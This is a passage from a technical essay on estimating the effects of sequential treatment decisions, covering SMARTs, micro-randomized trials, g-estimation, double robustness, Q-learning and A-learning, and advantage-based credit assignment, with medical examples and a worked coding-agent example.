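By the usual formula, a trial with two groups and one randomization needs about 785 people to detect an effect of 0.2 with 80% power, or about 890 with the same allowance for drop-out. The calculator's figure for the SMART is almost 40% higher because only half of the non-responders to a first treatment follow any one regime. In the pilot, about 62% of patients responded on average. If no one had responded, the SMART would have needed twice as many people as the simpler trial. Each further stage that randomized everyone between two options would double the number again. After ten such randomizations, only about one participant in a thousand would have followed any particular sequence of treatments.

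A trial needs even more people to find the better second treatment after one particular first treatment, because only non-responders to that first treatment provide evidence. If half of the participants start with it and 38% of those don't respond, only 19% of all participants contribute to this comparison. The trial would then need to enrol about 4,100 people to detect an effect of 0.2 with 80% power, even if no one dropped out.

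Few trials are this large. Petrakos and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 96% of published SMART protocols had planned only enough participants for single-stage comparisons. Pelham and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a difference between first treatments, and warn that their comparisons of second treatments had limited power. SMARTs therefore provide better evidence about which treatment to start with than about which to use next, although they were designed to study whole sequences.

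### Hundreds of randomizations per person

A phone app may make hundreds of decisions about each user, far too many for a trial to compare complete regimes. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomized trial for such cases in 2015. At every decision point, the app randomizes whether to deliver a treatment, such as a message encouraging the user to take a walk. Researchers then estimate the average effect of a single message.

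HeartSteps is an app, paired with an activity tracker, that encourages inactive adults to walk. In its first trial, 44 adults used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion and, if so, whether to suggest a walk or a short break from sitting. It sent nothing if the user was unavailable, for instance because sensors showed they were already walking. Each person could be randomized up to 210 times. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyses the data, reports 37 participants.

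On average, a suggestion increased steps over the next 30 minutes by 14%, or about 35 steps, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The increase was 66% at the start of the trial and faded over the following weeks. These results cover only the 30 minutes after a suggestion, whereas the app is meant to build a lasting habit.

#### The causal excursion effect

With 210 yes-or-no decisions, there are more than 10⁶³ possible sequences of messages. A blip that compares one message with none, followed by no further messages, is also impractical to estimate, because if each message has a 50% chance of being sent, almost no one will receive one message and then none for weeks.

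*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) instead defines effects as departures, or "excursions", from the trial's own randomization. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends this idea to an outcome at the end of the study. The distal causal excursion effect of a message at decision point t is the difference in mean final outcome between two versions of the trial, one that always sends a message at t if the user is available and one that never does. Both versions follow the trial's normal randomization at every other decision point. The continuation policy is therefore the one the trial used, so every participant who was available at t provides evidence, whatever messages came later.

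This effect includes everything a message changes afterwards. Suppose one message directly improves the final outcome by 3 points but makes the user 40 percentage points less likely to be available for the next one. If the next message would add 2 points and the app sends it half the time when the user is available, the first message has a total effect of 3 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.6 points.

The effect also depends on how often the app sends messages. In one of Qian's examples, two messages in a row annoy the user, and each reduces the benefit of the other. A trial with a higher probability of sending a message will then measure a smaller effect per message, even with identical users.

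#### Why centering protects the estimate

Final outcomes vary for many reasons unrelated to a particular message, so researchers usually subtract a prediction of the outcome to reduce noise. The model behind that prediction may be wrong, but centering the treatment indicator (subtracting the propensity from it) keeps the model's errors from biasing the estimate.

Let A be 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the propensity given the history H, and let g(H) be any prediction of the final outcome Y that uses only the history. For each decision at which the user is available, calculate:

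(A − p) / (p(1 − p)) × (Y − g(H))

At a given history, A equals 1 with probability p, so A − p averages zero. The prediction g(H) is fixed at that history, so its product with A − p also averages zero. The remaining term is Y multiplied by 1/p when the app sends a message and by −1/(1 − p) when it doesn't. Whatever the prediction, the average is therefore E[Y | H, A = 1] − E[Y | H, A = 0], the effect of the message at that history.

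For example, suppose the propensity is 0.6 and the mean outcome is 50 with a message and 45 without one. If a poor model predicts 20, the average is 0.6 × (1/0.6) × 30 − 0.4 × (1/0.4) × 25 = 30 − 25 = 5, which is the true difference. A good model that predicts 48 also gives 2 − (−3) = 5. The better prediction makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change what it estimates.

An ordinary regression lacks this protection when the probability of treatment depends on the patient's history. If an app sends more messages to people who are already active, and the regression underestimates how well active people do, it can attribute part of their success to the messages. Qian proposes two estimators that remain valid even if the outcome model is wrong.

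When Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, suggestions early in the study had a larger effect on the final outcome than later ones. A rule that gave more credit to the most recent decisions would have ranked them in the wrong order. But the trial was small and had only one final outcome per person. With 40 people and a propensity of 0.5, the standard error for the effect of a single suggestion would be about 0.32 standard deviations of the outcome, so the trial could detect such an effect only if it were very large. Qian's method gains precision by fitting a trend across decision points, which combines the evidence from many suggestions but can't identify which ones mattered.

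Centering works only if the propensity is correct. If an analyst in the example above believed it was 0.5 instead of 0.6, the good prediction would give an estimate of 4.8, close to the true effect of 5, but the poor one would give 16. In a micro-randomized trial, the app sets the propensity and can record it. Doctors' records contain no such number, so an analyst applying g-estimation to them, which uses the same centering, has to estimate the propensity from the doctors' choices.

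## Patient records without randomization: g-estimation

In the dialysis example from Vansteelandt and Joffe, sicker patients tend to get higher doses of erythropoietin, so a plain comparison of doses would be misleading. But doctors don't always give the same dose to patients with the same history. Suppose patients with a particular history get 10,000 units a week on average, and one of them gets 12,000. The history doesn't explain the extra 2,000. If nothing outside the history influenced both the dose and the patient's prospects, such deviations can be treated as if they had been randomly assigned at each visit, and g-estimation uses them to estimate the effect of each decision.

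### The structural nested mean model

Robins developed g-estimation to fit structural nested mean models, which describe the blip of each decision and almost nothing else. If the reference is no treatment, the blip at decision m is:

γₘ(h, a) = E[Y(a at m, then none) − Y(none at m, then none) | Hₘ = h, Aₘ = a]

In both potential outcomes, the treatments before m are the ones the patient actually received. The model is "structural" because it concerns potential outcomes, and a "mean" model because it describes only their averages. It is "nested" because it defines effects within groups of patients who share a history, and patients who share a history up to the third visit are a subset of those who share it up to the second.

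The analyst writes the blip as a formula with a few unknown numbers, called ψ. For dialysis, the formula could be (ψ₀ + ψ₁ × red cell level) × dose, under which the drug can help severely anaemic patients more than others. If every ψ is zero, the drug has no effect.

The blip formula doesn't specify how patients fare without treatment or how their condition changes between visits. An analyst who uses the g-formula usually has to model both, which can involve dozens of measurements per visit. Those models can also conflict with each other, so that no parameter values allow for zero effect. Vansteelandt and Joffe warn that an analyst with a large enough sample is then certain to find an effect of a treatment that does nothing, a problem called the "null paradox". A blip formula avoids this because setting ψ = 0 always gives zero effect.

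### The algorithm

G-estimation starts with the last decision, because no later treatment can obscure its effect. Wallace, Moodie and Stephens (2017), in *Generalized G-estimation and Model Selection*, set out a procedure for each stage, which in outline is as follows:

1. Estimate the propensity at this decision from the history. For a dose, estimate the expected dose.
2. Predict from the history how patients would have fared without this treatment.
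3. Find the value of ψ for which the outcome, once the analyst has subtracted the treatment's supposed effect, is unrelated to the choice among patients with the same history.
4. Subtract the estimated effect from each treated patient's outcome, move back one decision and repeat.

The third step works because of sequential exchangeability, which means that, given the history, the outcome patients would have had without the treatment doesn't depend on which option the doctor chose. Subtracting the true effect leaves an outcome with the same mean as that untreated outcome. If the adjusted outcome is still higher among treated patients than among untreated patients with the same history, the analyst has subtracted too little.

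To write this as an equation, let Uₘ(ψ) be the final outcome minus the blips of decision m and all later decisions. Vansteelandt and Joffe estimate ψ by solving:

Σᵢ Σₘ [dₘ(Hᵢₘ, Aᵢₘ) − E(dₘ | Hᵢₘ)] × [Uᵢₘ(ψ) − E(Uᵢₘ(ψ) | Hᵢₘ)] = 0

The sums run over patients i and decisions m. The analyst chooses the function d, which has one component for each unknown number in ψ. For a yes-or-no treatment with a single unknown number per decision, d can simply be A, so the first bracket becomes A − p, the gap between the choice and its propensity. The solution at each decision is then a ratio:

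ψₘ = Σ (A − p)(Y* − g(H)) / Σ (A − p)A

Here Y* is the final outcome minus the effects of later treatments, and g(H) is the prediction from step 2.

### The coding example, solved backwards

In the thousand coding runs, the agent used the debugger with probability 0.8 after a crash and 0.2 otherwise. We set g(H) to zero for simplicity. A successful run that used the debugger after a crash contributes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the numerator, and a successful run that crashed but did not use it contributes −0.8. Averaged over all thousand runs, the numerator is 0.016 and the denominator is 0.16, so the debugger's blip is 0.016/0.16 = 0.10.

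The next step is to subtract 0.10 from the outcome of every run that used the debugger. The 500 runs that read the code first had 366 successes, and 160 of them used the debugger, which leaves 366 − 16 = 350, or 0.70 per run. The 500 that edited at once had 278 successes, and 280 of them used the debugger, which leaves 278 − 28 = 250, or 0.50 per run. A coin flip decided whether a run read the code first, so the blip for that decision is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Both answers match the g-formula.

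This calculation never compared the first actions of runs in the same intermediate state. It therefore also gives 0.20 in the version of the example where some tasks are secretly harder, even though comparing runs within each state made reading look harmful there.

The same procedure can use the optimal continuation policy, as Wallace and colleagues do. The analyst then adds whatever the patient lost by not getting the best later treatment, instead of removing the later treatment's effect. In the example, the analyst adds 0.10 to every run that did not use the debugger. The averages become 0.80 and 0.60, so the blip is again 0.20.

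Errors in estimates of later blips carry over to earlier ones. If the analyst wrongly put the debugger's effect at 0.20, the adjusted averages would be 0.668 and 0.444, and the estimated first blip would be 0.224. Only 24% of the error carries over, because the two groups differ by 24 percentage points in how often they used the debugger.

### Two chances to get a model right

G-estimation is doubly robust, which means that it gives the right answer in large samples if either the propensity model or the model of untreated outcomes is correct, even if the analyst doesn't know which.

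Let p and m be the true propensity and the true mean untreated outcome at some history, and let p̂ and m̂ be the analyst's estimates of them. At the true blip, the adjusted outcome U is unrelated to the choice A given that history, so the average of (A − p̂)(U − m̂) is (p − p̂)(m − m̂). This product is zero if either estimate is correct, so the true blip still solves the equation.

When both models are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Suppose an analyst believes that the agent uses the debugger after 70% of crashes, when it actually does so after 80%. If the analyst correctly predicts a 0.3 success rate without the debugger, the estimated effect among crashed runs still equals the true effect of 0.10. Predicting 0.2 instead gives an estimate of 0.14, and predicting zero gives 0.225, more than twice the true effect.

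Moodie, Richardson and Stephens (2007), in *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, tested this property on simulated HIV patients. Starting the drug zidovudine (AZT) at the first visit changed a man's CD4 count a year later by 250 minus his initial count, so it helped only men who started below 250. The analyst had to recover the 250 from data on 500 patients. In one version, a coin flip decided who got the drug. In the other, doctors gave it more often to men with low counts, but the analyst still assumed a coin flip.

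| Prediction of the outcome without treatment | Propensity correct | Propensity wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 226 (standard error 305) | 2,783 (478) |
| Wrong (straight line) | 247 (24) | 197 (21) |
| Correct | 250 (17) | 251 (17) |

With the correct propensity, even the wrong prediction made the estimate far less noisy than no prediction. With the wrong propensity, only the correct prediction removed the bias. When both were wrong, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 35% of the time, but the resulting treatment rule was still close to the correct one. On average, it recommended starting treatment at the first visit for counts below 226 instead of 250.

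Double robustness doesn't protect against a wrong blip formula. If the drug helps only severely anaemic patients but the formula assumes the same benefit for everyone, g-estimation won't show who benefits, even with perfect models of the propensity and the untreated outcome. Wallace and colleagues observe that researchers had paid little attention to choosing between blip formulas, and derive a criterion that rewards a better fit and penalizes extra terms.

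### When doctors almost always choose the same option

At a given history, the denominator of the ratio averages p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of patients who get the treatment. This is 0.25 if half of them do and 0.0099 if 99% do, so a patient with the second kind of history gets about one twenty-fifth the weight of a patient with the first. G-estimation therefore gives little weight to histories at which doctors almost always make the same choice.

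Suppose half of the patients have each kind of history, and the treatment adds 0.10 to the outcome in the evenly split group and 0.50 in the other. A g-estimate that assumes a single effect would be 0.115, although the average effect across all patients is 0.30. Vansteelandt and Joffe consider this weighting desirable because the estimate comes mainly from patients who could realistically have received either option. They also argue that a population-wide average is seldom of scientific interest if some patients have almost no chance of one option. That is reasonable for a doctor deciding about borderline cases, but the estimate is little help in judging whether the near-universal practice is right.

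The more popular approach is inverse probability weighting, which Pelham's team used in the ADHD trial. With ordinary records, the analyst has to estimate the propensities first. In the coding example, the agent read first and used the debugger in 160 runs. Of these, runs in the good state get a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10, and runs that crashed get 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. Weighting gives the correct success rate of 0.80.

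Weighting needs no blip formula and gives the average effect for the whole population even if the effect varies between patients. But the weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. A patient who twice received an option with a 1% chance has a weight of at least 10,000, and a few such patients can dominate the result. Vansteelandt and Joffe compare weighting with g-estimation for a single decision where the effect is the same in every patient. If σ² is the outcome variance that treatment and history don't explain, the variance of the best g-estimate is proportional to σ²/E[p(1 − p)], and the variance of the best weighted estimate is proportional to σ² × E[1/(p(1 − p))]. For the two equal groups above, these come to 7.7σ² and 52.5σ², so weighting would need almost seven times as many patients for the same precision.

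Inverse probability weighting is also less suited to choosing a patient's next treatment. Analysts usually combine it with a marginal structural model, which describes how the population's mean outcome depends on the treatment sequence, averaged over the intermediate states. A blip can depend on the state, so it can show that a higher dose helps at one red cell level and harms at another.

For a single decision, ordinary regression is slightly more precise than g-estimation if the regression's model of the outcome is correct. But when treated and untreated patients differ greatly, regression compares them by extrapolating.

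### AZT in the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study

Moodie and colleagues also applied g-estimation to real records from the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, which has followed homosexual and bisexual men in four American cities since 1984. They selected 2,179 men with HIV but not AIDS who joined after AZT became available in March 1986, then excluded 48 who dropped out within a year or had already started the drug. The two decisions were whether to start AZT in the first six months and, for men who hadn't, whether to start in the next six. The outcome was the CD4 count at 12 months.

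Only 142 of the 2,131 men started AZT in the first period, and 166 started in the second. Because so few started, the records provide at most as much information about the first decision as roughly 530 men randomized by coin flip would. Nobody stopped taking AZT during the year, so the records can't show what stopping would have done.

A linear regression on both treatments and the two earlier CD4 counts suggested that AZT was harmful. Men who started in the second period had counts 74 cells lower at 12 months than men who didn't (95% confidence interval 44 to 104 lower). G-estimation found no clear effect of starting in either period. The blip formula for each decision had a constant and a term proportional to the latest CD4 count, and the confidence intervals for all four coefficients included zero.

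| Blip of starting in the second period | Propensity from CD4 count only | Propensity from more variables |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −39 (−85 to 7) | −14 (−62 to 33) |
| Change per CD4 cell | −0.063 (−0.192 to 0.067) | −0.105 (−0.236 to 0.026) |

The extra variables included symptoms and the use of drugs to prevent pneumonia, which helped predict who would start AZT.

Moodie and colleagues attribute the regression result to confounding, since men with low counts were more likely to start the drug. This can't be the whole explanation, because the regression already included those counts. Including them is a valid adjustment for the last decision in a sequence if the regression has the right form. The bias would have to come from the wrong form or from reasons for treatment that the regression omitted. Adding the other recorded reasons did not remove the association.

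The g-estimates are also less reassuring than four intervals containing zero suggest. For a man with a CD4 count of 400, the richer model implies an effect of −14 − 0.105 × 400 = −56 cells, not far from the regression's −74. The published intervals are for −14 and −0.105 separately, so they don't show how uncertain the combined effect is. The analysis therefore provides no clear evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that AZT had no effect on the counts either. Moodie and colleagues warn against concluding that the drug was useless, since a CD4 count after one year may miss its benefits.

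They also tried Murphy's 2003 method for estimating regrets, which doesn't separately predict the untreated outcome. With the richer propensity model, its interval for the second-period constant ran from −2,636 to 3,031, about 60 times as wide as the g-estimation interval.

### Reasons for treatment that nobody recorded

The main objection to all such analyses is that doctors may act on something missing from the records. A doctor might give a frail patient more of a drug after noticing how slowly they walk. The gap between the dose and its expected value would then partly reflect frailty, and g-estimation would attribute the effects of frailty to the drug. Double robustness doesn't help, because it assumes that the history contains every shared cause of treatment and outcome.

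Sensitivity analysis partly addresses possible violations of exchangeability. Following Robins and colleagues, Vansteelandt and Joffe let the probability of treatment depend on the patient's potential outcome without treatment as well as on the history. A number γ sets how strongly treatment depends on that potential outcome, and exchangeability holds when γ is zero. The records contain no information about γ, so the analyst repeats the estimate for a range of values, such as −1 to 1.

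In the coding example, crashed runs succeed 40% of the time with the debugger and 30% without it. Suppose an unlogged warning influenced the agent, so that the odds of getting the debugger differed between runs that would have succeeded without it and runs that would have failed. The ratio of these odds is e^γ.

| γ | Odds ratio | Debugger runs that would have succeeded without it | Effect of the debugger on those runs |
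|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 14% | +26 points |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | +10 points |
| 0.44 | 1.56 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 54% | −14 points |

A hidden influence with an odds ratio of 1.56 would be enough to explain away the whole benefit. Someone who knows the setting must judge whether an influence that strong is plausible. In a clinic, it is often hard to rule out, but a developer can log everything a language model reads before it acts.

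Another response is to look for an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. In a trial where some patients don't take the drug they were assigned, the random assignment can be the instrument. Vansteelandt and Joffe consider it an advantage of structural nested models that they can use instruments, because the same assumptions aren't enough to identify the population averages that marginal structural models describe. Using instruments lowers precision, increases bias in small samples and makes the estimates rely more on the blip formula. A related method needs exchangeability only at an identifiable subset of decisions, and uses the choices made there as instruments.

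### Why few researchers used it

In 2014, Vansteelandt and Joffe called g-estimation a "partially realized promise" because applied researchers seldom used it despite these advantages. Vansteelandt and Joffe mainly blamed a lack of ready-made software. Researchers could run inverse probability weighting with standard regression commands, but they usually had to write their own program for g-estimation.

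Survival time, a common outcome, also caused technical difficulties because many patients are still alive when a study ends. Removing a drug's supposed effect changes each patient's survival time and the time at which the study would have stopped observing them. To keep the comparison fair, the analyst may have to treat some recorded deaths as unobserved. This discards information and makes the estimating equation jump as ψ changes, so it may have no exact solution. Newer models of the cumulative risk of death avoid the problem.

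Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a coding task succeeds, raise a different problem. Statisticians usually model them on the log-odds scale, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. On that scale, subtracting a treatment's effect requires a model of the outcome given both history and treatment, so a correct propensity is no longer enough. An analyst can work with differences in probability instead, as in the coding example, but a formula for differences may imply success rates below 0 or above 1. Ratios are also difficult to use because a zero outcome stays zero whatever the analyst multiplies it by. For counts, Wallace and colleagues suggest replacing each zero with a small number such as 0.001.

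### Machine-learning versions

Long patient histories contain too many variables for an analyst to choose among by hand, but flexible prediction methods can overfit and bias the estimated effects. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020) adapts g-estimation so that almost any prediction method can be used to fit its models.

The standard doubly robust version is circular because it needs a prediction of the adjusted outcome, which depends on the blips that the analyst is trying to estimate. Lewis and Syrgkanis begin by avoiding this circularity. They use the history at each decision to predict the raw final outcome and each later treatment separately. In the coding example, reading first raises the success rate by 0.176 overall and lowers debugger use from 0.56 to 0.32. With a debugger effect of 0.10, the first blip can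 be calculated without a model of the adjusted outcome, as 0.176 − 0.10 × (0.32 − 0.56) = 0.20.

The algorithm splits the records into two halves, trains the prediction models on each half and applies them to the other, so that no model predicts a case it was trained on. It subtracts each prediction from the actual value, which leaves a residual, the unpredicted part of each outcome and treatment. Then, working backwards from the last decision, it removes the estimated effects of later treatments from the outcome residual and regresses the result on the residual of the current treatment.

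This version isn't fully doubly robust, but small errors in the prediction models still have little effect, because the bias depends on products of those errors. If two models are each off by about 0.1, the estimated effect is off by an amount on the order of 0.01. As the data grow, the prediction models' errors can therefore shrink much more slowly than the errors in the estimated blips. Lewis and Syrgkanis also give a version that selects the relevant terms of the blip formula from a long list, if only a few of them matter.

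The method was tested on simulated data with 450 state variables and two treatments. The nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 91% to 94.5% of simulations with 500 cases, and in 94% to 95% with 2,000 cases. However, the simulated records contained every confounder, and better prediction can't correct for confounders missing from real records. If treatment could be predicted perfectly, there would also be no remaining variation in treatment from which to estimate its effect.

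G-estimation is harder for long sequences, partly because the number of prediction models grows with the square of the number of decisions. Fifty decisions with one treatment each require 1,275 models of treatments and 50 of the outcome. Errors in later blips also carry back through every earlier stage, as the wrong debugger effect did. Lewis and Syrgkanis derive a limit on the total error that depends on κ, which measures how strongly the unpredictable part of one choice is related to all later choices. For the first of m decisions, the limit contains the factor (κᵐ − 1)/(κ − 1), which stays below 2 for any m when κ is 0.5 but exceeds a billion for fifty decisions when κ is 1.5.

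These are worst-case limits, and actual errors may be much smaller. But they suggest that the method is better suited to a patient who soon returns to routine treatment after an unusual dose than to a coding agent that picks an approach at turn 5 and builds on it for the next 45 turns.

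## Simulations in which the true effects are known

We can't observe the true effect of a decision in real records, so when two methods disagree, we can't tell from the records which is closer to the truth. Schulte and colleagues met this problem when they applied Q-learning and A-learning to data on 795 patients from STAR\*D, a large trial of treatments for depression. The first antidepressant hadn't helped these patients enough, so they and their doctors chose whether to switch treatments or add a second one. Both methods recommended switching if a patient's depression score was falling too slowly, but the cut-off was a slope of −1.09 with Q-learning and −1.66 with A-learning. A-learning would therefore switch more patients, and we can't tell from the data whether the additional patients would benefit.

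In a simulation, statisticians write the rule that generates the outcomes, so they know every true effect in advance and can measure the error in each method's estimates.

### Modelling the whole outcome or only the contrast

Q-learning, as biostatisticians use the term, models the full expected outcome and works backwards from the last decision:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the final outcome from the history and the last treatment.
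2. Predict each patient's outcome under every option for that treatment, and keep the highest prediction.
3. Treat this highest prediction as the outcome of the previous decision, fit a new regression, and repeat.

For two decisions, this gives Q₂(h,a) = E[Y | H₂ = h, A₂ = a], then V₂(h) = maxₐ Q₂(h,a), and then Q₁(h,a) = E[V₂ | H₁ = h, A₁ = a].

A-learning, short for advantage learning, models only the contrast between two options, C(h) = Q(h,1) − Q(h,0). This is enough to find the best regime, because the better option depends only on whether C is positive. Schulte and colleagues tested one version of A-learning, g-estimation with the optimal continuation policy. If every patient has the same propensity and the models are linear, A-learning and Q-learning can give identical estimates.

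### The cost of a wrong model

Schulte and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets per scenario, mostly with 200 patients each. Both methods always had the right formula for the contrast, which favours A-learning. They made the other models wrong by adding a curved term to the true outcome or propensity and leaving it out of the analyst's model. They compared the methods' mean squared errors, which reflect both bias and noise, and calculated the average outcome under each estimated regime as a share of the best achievable.

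| Scenario | A-learning's squared error divided by Q-learning's | Share of best outcome, Q-learning | Share of best outcome, A-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, all models correct | 1.06 and 2.74 | 97% | 95% |
| Two decisions, all models correct | 1.03 to 1.98 | 96% | 96% |
| Two HIV treatment decisions, outcome models wrong | 0.03 to 0.05 | 99.7% | 99.99% |

With correct models, Q-learning was more precise, especially about how the effect varies between patients (the 2.74), but its regimes were hardly better. A wrong propensity model had little effect on A-learning's results, as expected from its double robustness. With one decision and a strongly curved outcome, Q-learning's regime achieved about 10% less than A-learning's. If the curve was slight, Q-learning could still have the smaller error because its estimates varied less. With two decisions and both models wrong, neither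 method was consistently better.

The HIV scenario resembles the one that Moodie and colleagues used, with 1,000 patients and treatment decisions at the start and at six months. At the start, the correct rule was again to treat patients with CD4 counts below 250. A-learning put the threshold at 249 and Q-learning put it at 200. At six months, the correct threshold was 360, and A-learning estimated 360 while Q-learning estimated 320. Q-learning missed both thresholds because its regression fit a straight line to the average outcome without treatment, which bends at the threshold.

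These errors barely affected the average outcome, which was 1,117 cells under Q-learning's regime and 1,120 under the best one. Only about 4% of patients at each decision fell between the true and estimated thresholds, and the drug would have helped them only slightly. The estimates of the drug's effects were much worse. For a patient who starts with 200 cells, the drug adds 50, but Q-learning's estimate is zero. Such errors matter less when a doctor only needs to choose a treatment than when a training algorithm scales its updates by the size of each effect.

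### How errors spread backwards

Q-learning replaces each patient's recorded outcome with a prediction before it moves to an earlier decision, so errors in the last-stage model enter the data for the previous stage. A-learning keeps the recorded outcome and adds only the estimated loss from a worse later treatment.

In the coding example, Q-learning with a correct last-stage model predicts a best success rate of 0.9 if the program runs and 0.4 if it crashes. These predictions average 0.80 for runs that read the code first and 0.60 for runs that edited at once, so the estimated effect of reading first is 0.20, which is correct. If the last-stage model leaves out whether the program crashed, the debugger appears harmful, and the highest predictions are the success rates without it, 0.771 after reading first and 0.664 after editing at once. The estimated effect of reading first then falls to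 0.107, about half its true size. A-learning with the correct propensities would still estimate 0.20, even if it predicted the outcome equally poorly.

Even when the last-stage model is correct, a linear model of the first stage can also be wrong, because choosing the better last treatment for each patient means taking a maximum, which isn't linear. Suppose the benefit of the last treatment is normally distributed across patients with a standard deviation of 1. Giving the treatment only to those it helps raises the mean outcome by 0.08 if the average benefit is −1, by 0.40 if it is 0, and by 1.08 if it is 1. A linear first-stage model can't reproduce these unequal gains from equal steps in the average benefit. Schulte and colleagues derive the exact curve for a two-stage model and warn that the mismatch affects every earlier stage.

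*Robust Q-learning* (Ertefaie, McKay and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias at each stage in simulations with 2,000 patients. The first treatment had no effect, and only patients who didn't respond to it could benefit from the second. The paper's robust method uses the unpredicted parts of outcomes and treatments, much like Lewis and Syrgkanis's. The table gives the absolute bias in one coefficient per stage when the outcome depended on the patient's condition in a complicated way.

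| How the simulation assigned treatment | Standard Q-learning, last stage | Standard Q-learning, first stage | Robust method, last stage | Robust method, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| By a linear function of condition | 2.500 | 1.915 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| By a curved function | 0.797 | 7.235 | 0.093 | 0.009 |
| By a curved function with an interaction | 0.749 | 7.500 | 0.070 | 0.036 |

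With the curved functions, standard Q-learning's bias was about nine or ten times as large at the first stage as at the last. In a simpler scenario with a correct last-stage model, the bias was 0.006 at the last stage but 2.404 at the first, so much of the first-stage error must arise in the first-stage model itself. Random assignment removed almost all the bias, even though the outcome models were just as wrong.

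### When two options are almost equal

Taking a maximum also biases estimates upward, even if every model is correct. When two options are equally good, noise makes one of them look better, and both Q-learning and A-learning include this apparent gain in their estimates. If the estimated difference between the options has a standard error of s, the estimated gain from choosing the better one averages 0.40s when the true gain is zero. The bias falls to 0.08s if the true difference is s, and to less than 0.01s if it is 2s. The bias grows with the number of equally good options. With ten such options and independent estimates, each with a standard error of s, the highest estimate is on average 1.54s too high.

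This bias shrinks as the sample grows, but at an exact tie it shrinks only as fast as the standard error. Ordinary confidence intervals for earlier effects can therefore stay off-centre no matter how many patients a study has.

The bias distorts an earlier effect only if near-ties are more common after one early option than after another. Suppose the debugger makes no difference after a crash but clearly helps otherwise, and the standard error is 0.05. The estimated value of the crashed state is then 0.02 too high. Runs that edit at once crash 40 percentage points more often, so reading first looks 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 less useful than it is. Ertefaie and colleagues prove that ties don't cause this problem for their method if the first treatment doesn't influence the characteristics that determine the second treatment's effect. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting of this kind, and the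 robust method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.6% to 96.7% of the time. When the two treatments interacted, the intervals sometimes contained it slightly too rarely.

One remedy is to replace the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that shifts smoothly towards the better option. If option a has estimated value vₐ, its weight is proportional to exp(βvₐ), so a larger β favours the best option more strongly. When the options are tied and the standard error is 0.05, a softmax with β = 6 reduces the bias from 0.020 to about 0.004. But if β is too small, the softmax underestimates clear gains. For options worth 0 and 1, it gives 0.94 instead of 1 when β is 2.8.

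Chen, Austern and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation*, prove that confidence intervals become valid in large samples if β grows with the number of patients n at the right speed, typically faster than n^0.25 and slower than n^0.5. They tested three choices of β on 100 simulated data sets per setting. The table reports how often a 90% interval contained the true value of the best regime.

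| β | Neither treatment works, n = 1,000 | Neither treatment works, n = 10,000 | Only the first works, n = 1,000 | Only the first works, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^0.15 (too gentle) | 85% | 89% | 68% | 72% |
| n^0.26 (recommended) | 83% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| n^0.75 (close to a maximum) | 69% | 77% | 83% | 89% |

In the four settings that Chen and colleagues tried, the recommended choice reached 86% to 89% with 10,000 patients and 81% to 88% with 1,000. Each figure has a standard error of three to five percentage points.

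Near-ties matter only when the optimal policy makes the later decisions, because the analyst then takes a maximum over actions. With the advantage, the current policy makes those decisions, so the analyst averages over its choices instead.

### Skill and luck

Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, interpret the advantage as a causal effect, the difference between the expected result of an action and what would normally have happened in the same state. They assume that the agent observes the whole state, so that no hidden cause influences both its action and the result. Most methods first learn to predict outcomes and then calculate advantages from the predictions. Direct Advantage Estimation (DAE) instead fits the advantages to complete runs. It chooses estimates Â that minimize

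E[(Y − Σₜ Â(sₜ, aₜ))²], subject to Σₐ π(a|s) Â(s,a) = 0 in every state s.

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The constraint makes the estimates average to zero over the policy's choices, so an action gets credit only for doing better than the policy's average. Pan and colleagues describe the method as learning to distribute the outcome instead of predicting it. In their tests, it beat a standard way of estimating advantages in most environments.

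They also argue that advantages change less than expected outcomes as the policy improves, which makes them easier to learn. If an action affects only the next reward, its advantage doesn't depend on later behaviour. However, they expect advantages to be unstable when early actions lead to completely different branches, as an agent's choice of how to fix a bug might.

Advantages alone don't add up to the outcome of a run if chance also plays a part. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as an imaginary second player, "nature", that picks the next state after each action. Let V(s) be the expected outcome from state s under the current policy. The advantage of nature's move is

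B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a],

which is how much better the new state is than the agent could have expected after its action. For a run with a single reward at the end and no discounting, the outcome is exactly

Y = V(s₀) + Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The three parts are the expected outcome at the start, the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and the effects of chance (luck). In one example coding run, the agent read the code first, hit a crash anyway, used the debugger and passed the tests.

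| Event | Expected success afterwards | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.644 | | |
| Agent reads first | 0.732 | +0.088 | |
| Program crashes | 0.380 | | −0.352 |
| Agent uses the debugger | 0.400 | +0.020 | |
| Tests pass | 1.000 | | +0.600 |

If the tests had failed, the last luck term would have been −0.400 and neither action's credit would have changed. Whole-run credit with the average success rate as the baseline would instead give both actions +0.356 after a pass and −0.644 after a failure. "Skill" is an average effect, so we can't tell from the +0.020 whether the debugger caused this particular run to pass.

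### The same gain, divided in two ways

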